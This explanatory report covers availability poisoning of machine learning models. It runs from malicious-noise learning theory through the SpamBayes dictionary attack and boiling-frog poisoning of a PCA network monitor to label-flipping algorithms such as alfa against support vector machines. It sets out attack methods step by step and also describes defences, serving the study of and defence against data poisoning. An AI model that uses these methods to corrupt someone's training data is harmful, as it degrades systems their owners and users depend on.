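# Availability poisoning of machine learning models: label flipping, bilevel optimisation and the loss of accuracy they cause

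## What availability poisoning is and how its damage is measured

Availability poisoning is an attack in which someone corrupts part of a machine learning model's training data so that the trained model makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. A poisoned spam filter, for example, blocks more wanted mail and lets more spam through. A poisoned model of house prices is less accurate for houses in general, not just for one house the attacker wants to buy cheaply. The attacker doesn't need access to the model, so the attack is plausible wherever developers train on data from strangers. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways for outsiders to supply corrupted data. They can put it on the web for automated collectors to pick up, or send it directly to a system that learns from its users, such as a spam filter or a chatbot.

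The name comes from computer security, where an attack on availability keeps legitimate users from a service. A poisoned model still makes predictions, but so many are wrong that users can't rely on it, so the effect on them is much the same. Many papers call the attack indiscriminate or untargeted poisoning.

### Training, testing and loss

Most research on poisoning concerns supervised learning, in which the developer trains a model on examples with known answers. Each example is a pair (x, y), where the features x are numbers that describe the input and the label y is the correct answer. For an email, x might hold the count of each word, and y might be +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail.

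Developers usually divide their examples into three sets. They use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the numbers that turn features into a prediction. They use the validation set to make choices that training leaves open, such as how complex the model should be or when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps, so the model's error rate on it is a fair estimate of its error rate in use.

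A test set is a sample from the test distribution, which is all the inputs the model could meet, each with its probability of appearing. A filter that classifies 97% of all mail correctly will usually score within about one percentage point of that on a test of 1,000 emails, so a small difference between two test scores may be due to chance. Availability poisoning targets the model's accuracy on the whole distribution. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes an attacker who tries to raise the model's average error over that distribution.

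Training itself is a search for parameters θ that make the average loss small. A loss function ℓ gives each prediction a number, larger for a worse prediction, and the training procedure solves

minimise over θ: (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

where the sum runs over all N training examples. Nothing in this sum separates an honest example from a planted one. Both carry the weight 1/N, and the parameters shift to reduce the loss on both. If the planted examples pull hard enough, the parameters that best fit the whole training set fit the real data badly.

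### The support vector machine and the hinge loss

The first optimised poisoning attacks targeted the support vector machine (SVM), a type of classifier. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) extended the SVM to data that no boundary separates perfectly. A linear SVM computes a score f(x) = w·x + b, where w holds one weight for each feature and b is a constant. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points with score zero form the boundary, which is a line with two features and a hyperplane with more.

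If one boundary separates the two classes without error, many others do too. The SVM uses the one with the widest margin, the gap between the nearest examples on either side. Under the usual scaling, these examples have scores of +1 and −1 and the margin is 2/‖w‖, so a wider margin means smaller weights.

Real data rarely separate so cleanly. One could look for the boundary with the fewest training errors, but Cortes and Vapnik noted that this problem is in general NP-complete, which means that nobody knows an efficient method for solving it. They penalised each example instead by how far it falls short of the margin. In current notation that shortfall is the hinge loss:

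ℓ = max(0, 1 − y f(x))

A spam email (y = +1) with a score of 2 has a hinge loss of 0, because it lies on the correct side of the boundary and outside the margin. If its score is 0.4, the filter still classifies it correctly, but it lies inside the margin and its loss is 0.6. If its score is −3, its loss is 4. Koh and colleagues write the full training problem as minimising (λ/2)‖w‖² plus the average hinge loss, where λ sets how much weight a wide margin gets relative to errors on the training data.

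An attacker can use the shape of this loss to decide where to put poison. An example that lies beyond the margin on its own side has zero loss, and deleting it doesn't move the boundary. The remaining examples, called support vectors, alone determine the boundary, so a poisoned example does harm only if it becomes one of them. The loss also has no upper limit. If an attacker relabels a spam email with a score of 5 as legitimate, its loss rises from 0 to 6. The SVM can reduce that loss only by lowering the email's score, which also lowers the scores of similar spam.

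### Availability poisoning, integrity attacks and backdoors

The standard vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which classifies attacks by what they break. An availability breakdown disrupts other people's timely and reliable access to a system's services, while an integrity violation makes the system produce predictions that suit the attacker. Availability poisoning typically degrades the model on all samples, whereas integrity poisoning changes its behaviour on a small set.

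A fraudster who wants one particular email to pass the filter can plant training examples that resemble it, marked as legitimate. This is an integrity attack, and the filter works as before on everything else. If he instead teaches the filter to pass any email that contains a certain odd phrase, he has built a backdoor, and the phrase is its trigger. A backdoor also requires control of some inputs at test time, because somebody must put the phrase into the emails, whereas availability poisoning requires control of training data only.

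Unlike an availability attacker, an integrity attacker also wants the model's general performance to stay high, so that the developer deploys it. In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey on which the NIST classification draws, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) apply this to a customer who outsources all of the training. A dishonest contractor could pass the customer's accuracy check with a backdoored model, but not with one that errs everywhere. Availability poisoning is therefore mainly a threat to developers who run their own training on data they did not produce.

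NIST's availability class also includes two kinds of attack that are not availability poisoning in the sense used here: those that alter a model's parameters directly, and those that make it slow or costly to run without making it less accurate. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks on a subpopulation, such as all inputs that share certain features, as targeted poisoning, although they may have many victims. Cinà and colleagues treat the choice of victims and the choice of errors separately, so an availability attack does not have to cause every kind of error. For example, poison that sends all kinds of legitimate mail to the spam folder is still availability poisoning, even if the filter catches as much spam as before.

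### What the attacker wants, knows and can do

Papers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. In availability poisoning, the attacker's goal is to make the model's loss on clean data as large as possible. Researchers usually write this as a bilevel optimisation problem, in which one optimisation contains another.

A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and the training method. Koh and colleagues also let the attacker see the test set. Hardly any real attacker knows this much, but researchers assume it because it gives the worst case. A defence that holds against such an attacker should also hold against one who knows less.

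A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and usually works through a surrogate model. The attacker collects data similar to the developer's, trains the surrogate on it, computes the poison that harms the surrogate most, and adds that poison to the real training set. The attack works only if the poison also harms the developer's model, and according to Cinà and colleagues it often does.

Papers differ in how much they assume a black-box attacker knows. In *Manipulating Machine Learning* (Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues, 2018), a study of regression, the attacker knows the features and the learning algorithm but has no access to the training set or the trained parameters. Vassilev and colleagues would call that a grey-box attack, because they use "black-box" only for attackers who know almost nothing and can at most send the model queries. Two black-box results are therefore comparable only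 if both attackers had the same level of knowledge.

Capability covers what the attacker may change. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether they modify labels, inputs or both. In practice there are three cases:

- In label flipping, the attacker changes some labels and leaves the features alone, as a dishonest annotator could.
- An attacker who inserts examples adds new ones to the set, often with a free choice of features and label.
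- An attacker who alters existing examples changes their features. If the labels remain correct, this is a clean-label attack.

Clean-label attacks matter when the attacker doesn't control the labels. For example, anyone can submit a file to a service that collects malware, but antivirus software then labels it malicious or benign. In most papers, the poison must also be a possible input. Word counts in an email must be whole numbers, for instance, and Jagielski and colleagues keep every planted value within the range of the training data.

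### The poison rate

Let n be the number of clean training examples and p the number of poisoned ones. The poison rate is the share of the whole training set that the attacker controls:

poison rate = p / (n + p)

When the attacker flips labels or alters examples, the set does not grow, and n is simply the number he left alone.

Some papers instead report p/n, the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. Koh and colleagues' "3%" means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones, which is a poison rate of 2.9%. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (2024) follows the same convention. The difference is trivial at 3% but grows with the amount of poison, so a ratio of 25% is a rate of 20%, and a ratio of 100% is a rate of 50%. Jagielski and colleagues define both quantities and remark that earlier work rarely went above a rate of 20%, because an attacker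 who feeds data to a crowdsourcing project or a network monitor can seldom control more than a small part of the data.

Results at the same poisoning rate are not always comparable. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022) reports that larger training sets appear harder to poison at the same fraction, and that some experimenters shrink their training sets before attacking them. Results on a subsample may therefore overstate the damage the same rate would do to the full dataset.

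As a rough rule, researchers consider an attack effective if it adds more error than poison, a convention that *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) sets out. By this standard, an attack that adds 3% poison and lowers accuracy by one percentage point is ineffective.

### Measuring the damage

To measure the damage, an experimenter trains the model once with the poison and once without, then compares the two versions on the same test set. This has to be a clean holdout, meaning labelled data that the attacker could not have altered, because flipped test labels can cause both right and wrong predictions to be scored incorrectly.

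A classifier's results on such a test fall into four groups. With spam as the positive class, a true positive (TP) is spam that the filter catches and a false negative (FN) is spam that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a legitimate email that it blocks, and a true negative (TN) is one that it delivers. Vassilev and colleagues, who think that monitoring the standard metrics usually reveals availability poisoning, name accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the area under the curve. The first four follow from the counts:

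- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all emails that the filter gets right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of blocked emails that really are spam.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of spam that the filter catches.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), a kind of average that is low if either of the two is low.

These four measures depend on the threshold, the score above which the filter blocks an email. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of legitimate mail blocked at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a random spam email scores higher than a random legitimate one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing. AUC depends only on how emails are ranked, so poison that raised every score by the same large amount would leave it unchanged, even though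 the filter would then block all mail.

A regression model predicts a number, such as a price, so experimenters evaluate it with the mean squared error (MSE), (1/m) Σ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² over m test examples. Jagielski and colleagues measure an attack's success by how much it raises the test-set MSE. Because the errors are squared, one prediction that is off by 10 adds as much to the MSE as a hundred that are off by 1, so a few very bad predictions can cause a steep rise.

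This invented example shows how far classification metrics can diverge. A spam filter is tested on 200 spam and 800 legitimate emails before and after an attack on its training data.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spam caught, of 200 | 190 | 170 |
| Legitimate emails blocked, of 800 | 16 | 136 |
| Accuracy | 97.4% | 83.4% |
| Precision | 92.2% | 55.6% |
| Recall | 95.0% | 85.0% |
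| F1 | 93.6% | 67.2% |

Accuracy falls by 14 points to 83%, barely better than the 80% that a filter would score by blocking nothing, since 800 of the 1,000 test emails are legitimate. The filter's owner is probably worse off than with no filter, because it now blocks 17% of legitimate mail, up from 2%, and losing an invoice usually does more harm than seeing an advertisement. Accuracy misses this difference because it counts both errors equally. Precision captures the problem better, since 136 of the 306 emails in the spam folder are legitimate. Recall alone would understate the damage even more than accuracy does, as it drops by only 10 points.

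The gap between accuracy and precision widens as the positive class becomes rarer. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 emails were spam and that the poisoned filter made errors at the same rates as before. Its accuracy would hardly change, at 83.0%, but its precision would be about 9%. The spam folder would hold about ten legitimate emails for every spam email.

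## Theory of malicious noise and the first attacks on filters, 1985 to 2010

The theory of corrupted training data is older than the attacks. In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical model of learning now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In this model, an unknown rule gives every input its correct label, and the learner sees random labelled examples. For any distribution of inputs, the learner must find, with high probability, a rule that errs on at most a small share ε of new inputs.

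In 1985 Valiant dropped the 1984 model's assumption that every training example was correct. In the revised model, each example is correct with probability 1 − η, and with probability η an adversary supplies any example he chooses. This is malicious noise at rate η, and in a large training set η is the poison rate. The adversary has unlimited computing power and knows the true rule, the distribution and the internal state of the learner, so he is an extreme white-box attacker.

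Valiant deserves credit for the malicious noise model, since Michael Kearns and Ming Li themselves write in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that he began this line of study. Their own contribution, published in journal form in 1993, was to find out how much noise a learner can tolerate. Later papers disagree about the credit. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) names Valiant, while *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* names Kearns and Li.

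### Why no learner can beat the error floor

Kearns and Li's proof shows that an adversary can make two different rules produce the same training data. A simplified version of the proof needs only one email that the two rules classify differently.

In a training set of 1,000 emails, suppose 100 come from an attacker, so η is 10%. Of the 900 honest emails, 100 are copies of the same payment reminder. Two candidate rules agree on all other mail, but the reminder is spam under rule A and legitimate under rule B. If A is true, the honest copies are labelled "spam" and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled "legitimate". If B is true, the labels are reversed. Either way, the training set contains 100 reminders labelled "spam" and 100 labelled "legitimate", so no algorithm can determine which rule is true. A filter that always gives the reminder the same label will be wrong in one of the two cases,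 and its error rate on honest email will then be 11.1% (100 of 900).

In general, the two data sets match when the disputed email's share q of honest mail satisfies (1 − η)q = η. This gives the error floor for malicious noise:

q = η / (1 − η)

The floor on error equals the ratio of poisoned to clean examples. More computing power doesn't lower it, and neither does more data, because the conflicting labels grow in proportion.

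Kearns and Li state the result as a limit on the noise rate, which must be below ε/(1 + ε) to get the error below ε. Rearranging this formula gives the floor above. Kearns and Li also require the error to be below ε on positive and negative examples separately, so their construction uses four inputs, two on which the rules agree and two on which they differ.

An ideal learner can reach this floor by choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples. The true rule disagrees only with poisoned examples, a share η of the data, so the chosen rule disagrees with at most that share. Even if all its disagreements are with honest examples, they make up at most η/(1 − η) of those examples. Kearns and Li guarantee an error below ε for this method only if the noise rate is under ε/4, but *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) gives the sharper result.

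The rule that makes the fewest training errors is hard to find, the same problem that led Cortes and Vapnik to the hinge loss. Kearns and Li show that finding it can be hard even for conjunctions, rules that require several features to be present or absent together. Getting close to the highest tolerable noise rate for conjunctions is at least as hard as improving on the best known approximation for set cover, a classic optimisation problem. Practical learners therefore minimise something other than the number of errors, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, and poisoning can raise their error far above the theoretical minimum.

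### Nasty noise

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002), in *PAC learning with nasty noise*, let the adversary choose which honest examples to replace, which he can't do under malicious noise. Their adversary sees the whole honest training set, then replaces a share η of it with the same number of his own examples.

Nasty noise nearly doubles the error floor at low noise rates. If 200 of 1,000 honest emails are copies of the payment reminder, the adversary replaces 100 of them with copies that carry the opposite label. The developer again sees 100 copies with each label, but the reminder now makes up 20% of honest mail. The error floor for nasty noise is therefore 2η, or 20% at 10% noise, compared with 11.1% for malicious noise.

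The adversary in this example changed only labels, so label flipping alone is enough to reach 2η. Blanc confirms that the floor is the same for an adversary who can only alter labels. Malicious noise is closer to an outsider adding examples to a dataset, and nasty noise is closer to a dishonest annotator who can choose which examples to spoil.

Random mistakes do much less harm than an adversary's. Kearns and Li cite Dana Angluin and Philip Laird's finding that, for some classes of rule, efficient algorithms can cope with labels flipped by chance at any constant rate below 50%. Random flips would leave most copies of the payment reminder with the right label, whereas the adversary does his damage by concentrating all the errors on one kind of input.

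Both lower bounds on error hold only for a model that always gives the same answer to the same input. A filter that tosses a coin for each payment reminder is wrong half the time under either rule, so its error in the malicious example is 5.6% instead of 11.1%. Tossing a coin on the two disputed inputs in Kearns and Li's own construction also halves the error, so this result does not extend to models that toss coins, although they remark that all their results do. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* reports a randomised learner that tolerates slightly more noise than ε/(1 + ε).

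Blanc calculates the best possible error for randomised models. At 10% noise, it is 5.6% for malicious noise and 15% for nasty noise. The nasty-noise figure falls to 10% if the learner knows the distribution of inputs or if the adversary can only change labels. Blanc also objects that the classic proof depends on a single input that appears many times in the data. Where no input is that common, a model with fixed answers can do about as well as a randomised one. The 11.1% and 20% errors for models with fixed answers are therefore the most an adversary can force in the worst case, and the error on real data may be lower.

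### Worm signatures and the first taxonomy

Kearns and Li also found that learners tolerate much less noise when they see examples of only one class. For a conjunction over n yes/no features, learned from positive examples alone, the tolerable noise rate is below ε/(n − 1), where ε is the target error. With 101 features and a target error of 10%, the noise rate must be below 0.1%.

Some early security systems learned to block worms, which are programs that spread copies of themselves across a network. A signature generator collected suspicious traffic, looked for byte patterns that the samples shared, and blocked later traffic that matched. Anyone who could make traffic look suspicious could therefore add to the training data. In 2006 Roberto Perdisci and colleagues had a worm send fake suspicious traffic alongside each real copy, so that the generator could no longer extract a useful signature.

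The same year, James Newsome, Brad Karp and Dawn Song published attacks on a generator named Polygraph. Most of them made it miss worms, but one, the "correlated outlier" attack, was meant to make it block harmless traffic. The attacker adds features of ordinary traffic to worm samples, and the learner comes to treat those features as signs of a worm. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues wrote in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that Newsome and his co-authors didn't evaluate this attack on a real system. Simon Chung and Aloysius Mok attacked another generator, Autograph, with a similar aim. Their attacking machine first did enough to be marked as suspicious, then sent traffic that resembled legitimate requests. Autograph wrote blocking rules from that traffic, which cut off legitimate users.

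Marco Barreno and colleagues drew up a taxonomy of such attacks in 2006. The fuller version by Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sorts attacks along three axes:

- A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack exploits the errors of a finished model.
- An integrity attack lets harmful inputs through as false negatives, while an availability attack usually blocks harmless ones as false positives.
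- A targeted attack concerns one particular input, while an indiscriminate attack concerns a broad class of them.

Barreno and colleagues distinguish integrity attacks from availability attacks by the kind of error they cause, regardless of how many inputs are affected. They class poisoning that blocks only a rival's bid as an availability attack, and poisoning that lets all kinds of spam through as an integrity attack. This report would classify the two the other way round.

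### The dictionary attack on SpamBayes

Researchers had already poisoned spam filters on a small scale. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam they used to train and test a filter. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because the filter blocked more legitimate mail. Since they changed the test spam as well as the training spam, the figures don't show how much of the drop came from the training data.

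In 2008 Nelson and colleagues ran a much more thorough attack on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes gives every word, or token, a score based on how often it appears in each class of training mail. If s(w) is the share of training spam that contains the word w, and h(w) is the share of legitimate mail that contains it, the raw score is

P(w) = s(w) / (s(w) + h(w))

A score near 1 points to spam and a score near 0 to legitimate mail. Because a score based on two or three emails is unreliable, SpamBayes then pulls it towards a default value x:

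f(w) = (k·x + N·P(w)) / (k + N)

Here N is the number of training emails that contain the word, and k is the weight of the default.

To classify a new email, the filter takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them into one message score:

I = (1 + H − S) / 2

H comes from a statistical test, Fisher's method, and is close to 1 when the words' scores are high as a group. S is the same calculation with 1 − f(w) in place of f(w), so it is close to 1 when the scores are low. By default, the filter delivers an email with a score of up to 0.15, labels it spam above 0.9 and "unsure" in between.

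The attacker sends emails filled with ordinary words. The developer correctly labels them as spam and trains on them, which raises the spam score of every word they contain. The scores of less common words change most. In an invented example, the attacker adds 101 emails, each containing the words "meeting" and "quorum", to a training set of 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate emails. If "meeting" was in 500 legitimate emails and 50 spam emails, its raw score rises from 0.09 to 0.23, so it still indicates legitimate mail. If "quorum" was in 10 legitimate emails and no spam, its score rises from 0 to 0.91. Legitimate emails contain many such less common words, which count as evidence of spam after the attack.

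Nelson and colleagues also worked out that the best attack email would include every word that might appear in legitimate mail, because adding one word doesn't change the score of any other, and a higher word score never lowers the message score. They approximated this email with two word lists, the 98,568 words of the Aspell spelling dictionary and the 90,000 most frequent words in a collection of posts from Usenet, an internet discussion system. For comparison, they simulated an optimal attack that included every possible token.

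They tested poison rates from 0.1% to 10% on a training set that began with 10,000 emails. At 1%, or 101 attack emails, the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The optimal attack soon led it to label all legitimate mail as spam. Barreno and colleagues give a fuller breakdown for smaller training sets of about 1,000 emails, again with 1% poison:

| Training data | Legitimate mail delivered | Legitimate mail marked unsure | Legitimate mail marked spam | Spam marked spam |
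|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 97% | 2.5% | 0.0% | 80% |
| Aspell list | 66% | 23% | 12% | 98% |
| Usenet list | 47% | 29% | 24% | 99% |
| Every token | 4.6% | 12% | 83% | 100% |

The Usenet list did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. If half of the test mail is spam, the list raises spam recall from 80% to 99% but lowers precision from about 100% to about 80%. Precision understates the harm because it excludes the 29% of legitimate mail marked unsure. Users who keep such mail in a separate folder may overlook it, and those who leave it in the inbox have to sort it themselves.

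A loss of this size from 1% poison is far above the theoretical floors, which at that rate are about 1% for malicious noise and 2% for nasty noise. SpamBayes scores each word separately instead of looking for the rule with the fewest training errors, so one email can shift 90,000 scores at once. The poison rate also understates the size of the attack, because it is measured in emails and the attack emails were very long. At a rate of 2%, the Usenet emails contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original training mail, so a limit on the length of training emails would have made the attack much harder.

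Besides RONI, a defence that tests each email's effect on accuracy before training on it, Nelson and colleagues tried recalculating the filter's two thresholds from the training data. This kept legitimate mail out of the spam folder, but even at 1% poison the filter labelled almost all spam as unsure. New thresholds would have restored the filter if the poison had raised all scores by a similar amount, but the attack had made legitimate mail and spam harder to tell apart.

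### Gradual poisoning of anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when something departs from them. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, a later paper, describes earlier poisoning research as limited to simple detectors of this kind. That description overlooks the SpamBayes work, but anomaly detectors did introduce a new problem. They often retrain on recent traffic, so an attacker can gradually change what they classify as normal.

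In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied a network monitor based on principal component analysis (PCA). The monitor records the volume of traffic on every link. PCA finds the few directions, or combinations of links, along which these volumes vary most, and the monitor treats variation along them as normal. It raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside those directions.

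An attacker who plans to flood one route can send extra traffic along it during training. The volume on that route then varies more, PCA shifts the directions it treats as normal towards that variation, and the later flood stands out less. In tests by the same group in 2008, the monitor missed 4% of floods after training on clean data. Extra traffic averaging 4% on the links of the chosen route doubled that rate, and 10% raised it to 24%. The most effective attackers watched the route's first link and added more traffic when it was already busy.

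The attack worked even better when it was gradual. In the "boiling frog" version, the attacker increased the volume by 5% each week, and after three weeks a flood had a 50% chance of going unnoticed. Using more principal components didn't help. To fix this, the researchers replaced ordinary PCA with a robust version. Ordinary PCA looks for the directions with the largest variance, and variance squares each deviation, so a few large bursts count heavily. The robust version measures spread by the median deviation, which a small share of extreme values can hardly change.

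This is mainly an integrity attack, because it aims to hide one flood. It is relevant to availability poisoning because it shows how repeated retraining can turn small amounts of poison into a large shift.

Marius Kloft and Pavel Laskov calculated limits on that shift in 2010 for a simpler detector. It stores the average, or centroid, of n normal points and rejects any point further from it than a radius r. The best poison point lies just inside the radius, in the direction the attacker wants to move the centroid. If every new point has weight 1/n in the average, each poison point moves the centroid by r/n. With n = 1,000, an attacker who supplies all the new data needs 5,000 points to move it by five radii. If the detector instead averages all the data it has accepted, each new point counts for less than the one before. After i poison points the centroid has moved by about r·ln(1 + i/n),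 so moving it by five radii takes about 147,000 points.

An attacker who supplies only a share ν of the new data faces a tighter limit, because honest points keep pulling the centroid back. The two forces balance when νr = (1 − ν)d, where d is the average distance moved, so

d = r·ν / (1 − ν)

This is the same fraction as in the lower bound on error under malicious noise. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can shift the centroid by only 11% of the radius on average, however long he continues, and would need half of the data to shift it by a full radius. The calculation assumes that the detector keeps accepting all honest points. If it starts to reject some of them as the centroid moves away, the honest data pulls the centroid back less strongly and the attacker can shift it further.

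## Label flipping against support vector machines and later models, from 2011

The theory of nasty noise sets limits on what an adversary with unlimited computing power could do by changing labels. From 2011, researchers studied how a real attacker could find which labels to change for the greatest effect, starting with the SVM.

An attacker can change labels wherever users help produce them, as in spam filters that learn from feedback. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, also mention PDFRate, an online tool that detects malware in PDF files and may ask users to check its labels for the files they submit.

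### Random and chosen flips

In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov compared random label flips with flips chosen by an attacker. According to Goldblum and colleagues, the chosen flips harmed even learners trained to withstand wrong labels.

Xiao, Xiao and Eckert, in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines* (2012), measured the difference on artificial data with two features. A straight line separated the classes in one pattern, and a parabola in the other. They tested linear SVMs and SVMs with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel. A kernel measures the similarity between two examples and replaces the dot product in the SVM's formula. The RBF kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which is close to 1 for neighbouring examples and 0 for distant ones, so the boundary can curve around groups of examples.

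Each SVM learned from 100 examples, 20 of them with flipped labels. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert flipped labels at random, nearest to the boundary first (as a careless annotator might), furthest from it first, or with an algorithm of their own called alfa. These were the error rates on 800 clean test examples:

| Pattern and SVM | No flips | Random | Nearest | Furthest | alfa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
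| Straight, linear | 1.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% | 9.5% | 21.8% |
| Straight, RBF | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 26.5% | 32.4% |
| Parabolic, linear | 23.5% | 28.8% | 29.2% | 40.5% | 48.0% |
| Parabolic, RBF | 5.1% | 9.4% | 10.1% | 12.9% | 40.8% |

Random flips added at most 5.3 percentage points of error, while alfa added 20 to 36. Random flips pull the boundary in different directions and largely cancel out, whereas alfa picks flips that pull it in the same direction.

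This also explains why defences against random noise fail here. Biggio and his co-authors had designed an SVM that assumes every label has the same independent chance of being wrong. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that it withstood random flips but still lost much of its accuracy under alfa, whose flips are not independent.

### The attacker's problem

Suppose the attacker may change at most L of the n training labels. Let y be the true labels, z the labels after the attack, and f_z the SVM that the developer trains on z. The attacker's problem is then

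maximise over z: the error of f_z on the true labels

subject to: zᵢ ≠ yᵢ for at most L examples

This is a bilevel problem because finding f_z requires training the SVM, which is itself an optimisation problem. The attacker also can't compute the error over the whole test distribution, so Xiao, Biggio and colleagues replace it with the hinge loss on the training examples with their original labels, plus the SVM's usual penalty on large weights. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) instead gives the attacker a separate validation set.

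Trying every combination of flips is infeasible. There are about 1.6 × 10²⁷ ways to choose 20 labels out of 200, and each requires training a new SVM. At a million SVMs per second, the search would take about 50 trillion years. Xiao, Xiao and Eckert tried to find the best 20 flips among 300 examples by exhaustive search and gave up after a month on a 12-core workstation.

Each flip moves the boundary, which changes how much damage every other flip would do, so the attacker cannot rank the labels once and flip the top 20.

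### Four algorithms for choosing labels

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues compare four approximate methods. Alfa, which they revised from the 2012 paper, replaces the attacker's problem with an easier one. It seeks labels that fit the poisoned SVM well and the clean SVM badly:

minimise over z: (loss of f_z on z) − (loss of f_y on z)

Here f_y is the SVM trained on the true labels. The developer also wants the loss of f_z on z to be small, so attacker and developer no longer pull in opposite directions and the two levels merge into one problem. The algorithm has five steps:

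1. Train an SVM on the clean data. For each example, record its hinge loss under the true label and under the opposite one.
2. Give each example a number qᵢ between 0 and 1, which says how far to flip its label. The sum of these numbers may not exceed L.
3. Hold the SVM fixed and find the best values of qᵢ. This is a linear programme, meaning that the objective and the constraints are all linear.
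4. Hold the qᵢ fixed and retrain the SVM on two copies of each example, one with the true label and weight 1 − qᵢ, the other with the opposite label and weight qᵢ. This is a quadratic programme, like ordinary SVM training.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the values settle, then flip the L labels with the largest qᵢ.

In the first round there is no poisoned SVM yet, so alfa sets the poisoned SVM's losses to zero and picks the examples furthest on the correct side of the clean SVM's boundary. Later rounds account for how the SVM changes when it is trained on the flipped labels. In an invented example, the clean SVM gives spam email A a score of 5 and spam email B a score of 2. Relabelling A as legitimate would raise its loss under the clean SVM by 6, compared with 3 for B, so A looks like the better choice.

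Now suppose the retrained SVM scores A at 4 and B at −2. For A, its loss is 5 higher with the false label than with the true one. For B, its loss is 3 lower with the false label, because retraining has already moved B to the legitimate side. Subtracting these differences leaves a gain of 1 for A and 6 for B, so alfa flips B. Alfa thus drops flips that the retrained SVM does not fit and collects flips that reinforce one another. In the 2012 experiments, it settled within 5 to 10 rounds and took about three seconds on 300 examples.

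Alfa-cr, where "cr" stands for "continuous relaxation", treats labels as numbers that can vary smoothly. If a label changes very slightly, the same examples stay on the margin, and a set of linear equations gives the change in the SVM. The attacker can therefore compute the gradient of the loss on the true labels with respect to each training label. He moves all the training labels a small step in the direction that raises this loss, retrains the SVM and repeats. At regular intervals, the algorithm fully flips the labels that have moved furthest, one more each time, until it has flipped L labels.

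Alfa-tilt, a modified version of the 2011 attack, tries to rotate the boundary as far as possible. It draws a random boundary and flips labels that both this boundary and the clean SVM classify correctly by a wide distance. An example far beyond the margin has no influence while its label is correct, but it can become a support vector once the label is wrong. The random boundary coordinates the flips in the two classes so that they turn the SVM's boundary the same way. The algorithm then retrains the SVM, measures the angle between the old and new boundaries, and starts again with another random boundary, keeping the set of flips that gives the largest angle. (The published formula maximises the cosine of the angle, which would favour the smallest rotation, but this is apparently a slip.)

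The correlated clusters method is a greedy search. It starts with a pool of randomly chosen single flips, retrains the SVM for each one and counts the errors on the true labels. It then tries random changes to these sets of flips, makes the change that causes the most errors, and discards the set that causes the fewest. If a set grows beyond L flips, the algorithm reverses one. The method is much slower than alfa because every trial requires training a new SVM, but it measures actual errors instead of hinge loss or rotation.

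### How much damage the flips did

Xiao, Biggio and colleagues first tested the four methods on artificial data like that of the 2012 paper, flipping 20 of the 200 training labels (10%) and measuring error on 800 test examples. On the parabolic pattern, correlated clusters raised the error of an RBF SVM from 2.5% to 21.75%, a rise of 19 points, which is well above the informal threshold for an effective attack. Correlated clusters was also the best method against a linear SVM on the straight pattern, where alfa-cr and alfa-tilt beat alfa.

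They then took 500 training and 500 test examples from each of five public datasets and tuned the SVM's settings for each. With 20% of the labels flipped, the four methods raised the error to close to 50%, about as bad as random guessing. Random, nearest-first and furthest-first flips hardly reached 30%. Correlated clusters was particularly effective on two of the datasets, but on two others alfa and alfa-tilt did about as much damage with far less computing.

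The 2012 results were more extreme, with alfa bringing RBF SVMs to 50% error on many of ten datasets by flipping only 10% of labels. Those training sets had 200 examples each, and Xiao, Xiao and Eckert found that the share of flips needed to reach 50% error grew with the size of the training set for RBF SVMs, though not for linear ones. An RBF SVM trained on tens of thousands of examples may therefore need a considerably larger share of flipped labels to reach the same error.

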